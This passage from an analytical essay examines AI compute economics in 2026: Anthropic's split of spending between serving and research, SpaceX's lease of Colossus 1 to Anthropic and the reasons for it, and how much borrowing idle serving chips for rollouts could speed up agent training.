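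The shortage may also be easing. Anthropic's revenue grew about 2.5-fold in the second quarter of 2026, to $11.6 billion, but only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). By December, The Information was running a headline about unsold servers and falling rental rates for NVIDIA chips alongside its article *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Lower rental rates reduce the opportunity cost of rollouts, so borrowing serving capacity looks better at the end of 2026 than it did in the spring.

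### When training comes before paying users

A company may decide that training is worth more than some of its customers' requests. Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence for this. In the first half of 2026, the company earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers. It couldn't meet demand, yet it put at least two-thirds of its compute elsewhere. (An extra dollar of serving would probably have earned less than the average, since many subscribers pay a flat fee.)

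Anthropic's spending on serving paying customers rose about 2.3-fold in a year, while its spending on research compute rose about fivefold. Serving's share of compute fell from 44% to 27% because research grew faster, not because Anthropic took chips away from users.

Patel and AJ write that DeepSeek served its models very slowly, at about 20 tokens per second, so that it could batch many users together and keep more chips for internal use. OpenAI may also have freed chips when it shut down its video model Sora in 2026 and focused on its core products. Jacobs doesn't report where any freed chips went, so the closure is weak evidence of a shift to training.

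For the fleet in the example, diverting chips to training costs more at the daytime peak than at night. At night, the company gives up only the rent it could charge for the chips or the value of running low-priority jobs on them. At the peak, it gives up serving paying customers, and if it misjudges demand it may have to buy short-term capacity, which Anthropic says usually costs more per unit. Training would have to be very valuable to justify using chips at the peak instead of waiting until night.

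### Colossus 1, from training to serving

The best-known large data center to change use, Colossus 1, switched from training to serving. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built it mainly for its own model, Grok, and merged with SpaceX in February 2026. In May, SpaceX leased the whole site to Anthropic, along with part of the newer Colossus 2.

Anthropic said the new capacity would directly help its Pro and Max subscribers. On the same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and removed its peak-hour restrictions for those subscribers. The chips would mainly do inference for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. These statements describe plans from May, and Anthropic hasn't published a record of how it used the chips afterward.

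Outside accounts of SpaceX's reasons focus on technical problems. Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, pointed to the mix of chips, which it put at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. In synchronized training, the fast chips sit idle until the slow ones finish. Mirae reported that xAI used only 11% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

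The 11% is a share of peak speed, not of time, so the chips could have been busy all day, although Tom's Hardware wrote in its description of the bank's report that the other 89% was going to waste. The mix of chip types explains little of the low figure. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100 or H200. If every chip got the same amount of work and waited for the slowest, the waiting would reduce the cluster's speed by 12%, which would lower a normal 40% to about 35%. Most of the gap between 40% and 11% must have another cause, such as software or the network.

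Bloomberg reported such problems in June. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX ran into latency when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and the site's network was aging. Distance alone can't have caused the delay, because light crosses 10 miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Slow network equipment or too little bandwidth is a more likely cause.

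The companies themselves gave simpler reasons. Musk wrote that he was willing to lease the site because training had already moved to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (2026). SpaceX's S-1 presents the lease as a way to earn money from unused capacity and, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), says that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2. SpaceXAI's announcement, *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), advertises Colossus 1 as suitable for training, fine-tuning and inference, and mentions no technical fault.

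These statements confirm that SpaceX had moved its training and had chips to rent. They don't rule out technical trouble, which would have been a good reason to move and awkward to disclose shortly before a stock offering. The stronger claim, that the site couldn't train Grok at all, is doubtful. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 online essay on the growth of computing, xAI pretrained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s in 2024. xAI brought its first large Colossus cluster online that same year.

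The reported faults would matter little for rollouts, which don't need identical chips or a fast network across the site. Colossus 1 could probably have supplied rollouts to a trainer at one of SpaceX's other campuses. SpaceX rented it out instead, which suggests that extra rollouts for Grok were worth less to it than $1.25 billion a month, at least just before its stock offering.

Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that SpaceX could then use the chips for Grok. By October the deal had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither side could give notice before early 2027. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), SpaceX also rents chips to Reflection AI, a startup that is still training its models. SpaceX's customers therefore need chips for training as well as serving.

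### Does spending on chatbots speed up agent training?

If serving chips can generate rollouts, money spent on chatbots might also bring better agents sooner. Patel and AJ expected something like this and wrote that shared use would give models more compute than the largest training clusters could alone. The estimated size of the effect depends on which chips are counted.

Idle hours give a small, one-time gain. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a company's research compute grows by a factor of $r$ a year, an extra share $g$ puts it ahead by

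$$\text{lead in years} = \frac{\ln(1+g)}{\ln r}$$

If research compute grows fourfold a year, the 7% gained by borrowing every idle night would put a company 18 days ahead of where it would otherwise be. If all the borrowed time went to agent training, and agent training was a quarter of research compute, agent training would be about 65 days ahead. The lead grows from year to year only if the serving fleet grows faster than the rest of the company's compute.

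A company can add more compute by permanently moving its older chips to rollouts and keeping its newest ones for users. If Anthropic did this with a fifth of its serving fleet, its research compute would rise by 10%, a lead of under four weeks. Moving the entire fleet would add only 51%, a lead of about three and a half months, and the company would lose nearly all its revenue.

A slump in demand could free many chips at once. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic has to keep paying its suppliers while its customers can leave at any time. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. If the cost of serving, including free users, grew to four times its level in the first half of 2026, it would still be only about $24 billion a year, so most of the ordered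 capacity would be available for research, or idle, even without a slump. A slump would also make it harder to pay for the chips, so it isn't a dependable way to speed up training.

The third group is chips that someone would have bought anyway. The five best-supplied AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, and many of Meta's chips ran the systems that select posts and advertisements. A lab with no chatbot could have rented some of the world's other chips for rollouts. Likewise, if a lab would have bought a chip for research anyway, the estimate shouldn't count that chip's rollouts as added by the chatbot.

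Serving can slow training when chips are scarce, because the two compete for the same supply. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 and names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. At 30% higher prices, a fixed research budget covers 23% fewer chips. Training demand caused part of that increase, and long contracts protect the labs from some of it. But if serving raised prices by 7%, that would cancel the gain from training on serving chips that are idle at night.

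Revenue is a much stronger link between chatbots and agent training. After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion left from the first half of 2026, more than twice what it spent on research compute. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grows by a factor of about 3.55 a year while funding keeps rising, and would grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year if funding stopped rising. After one year, rising funding would give 2.5 times as much compute as flat funding, far more than a gain of 7%. Investors also pay for much of this growth. The Information reports that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. So spending on chatbots probably speeds up agent training, but mostly by attracting money for other chips.

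Extra compute is also useful only if it makes agents better. In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* questioned whether RL teaches models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. It cited tests in which the original model solved more problems than the RL-trained version when both had the same number of attempts per problem, between 8 and 400. Later agents such as Composer 2 make it harder to argue that RL teaches no new abilities, although some of Composer 2's gains came from extra pretraining.

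Diminishing returns, like those in ROSE's tests with borrowed GPUs, are a more certain limit. The leads of 18 and 65 days assume that a borrowed chip-hour contributes as much to training as any other, so the real leads would probably be shorter for a fleet with this much slack.
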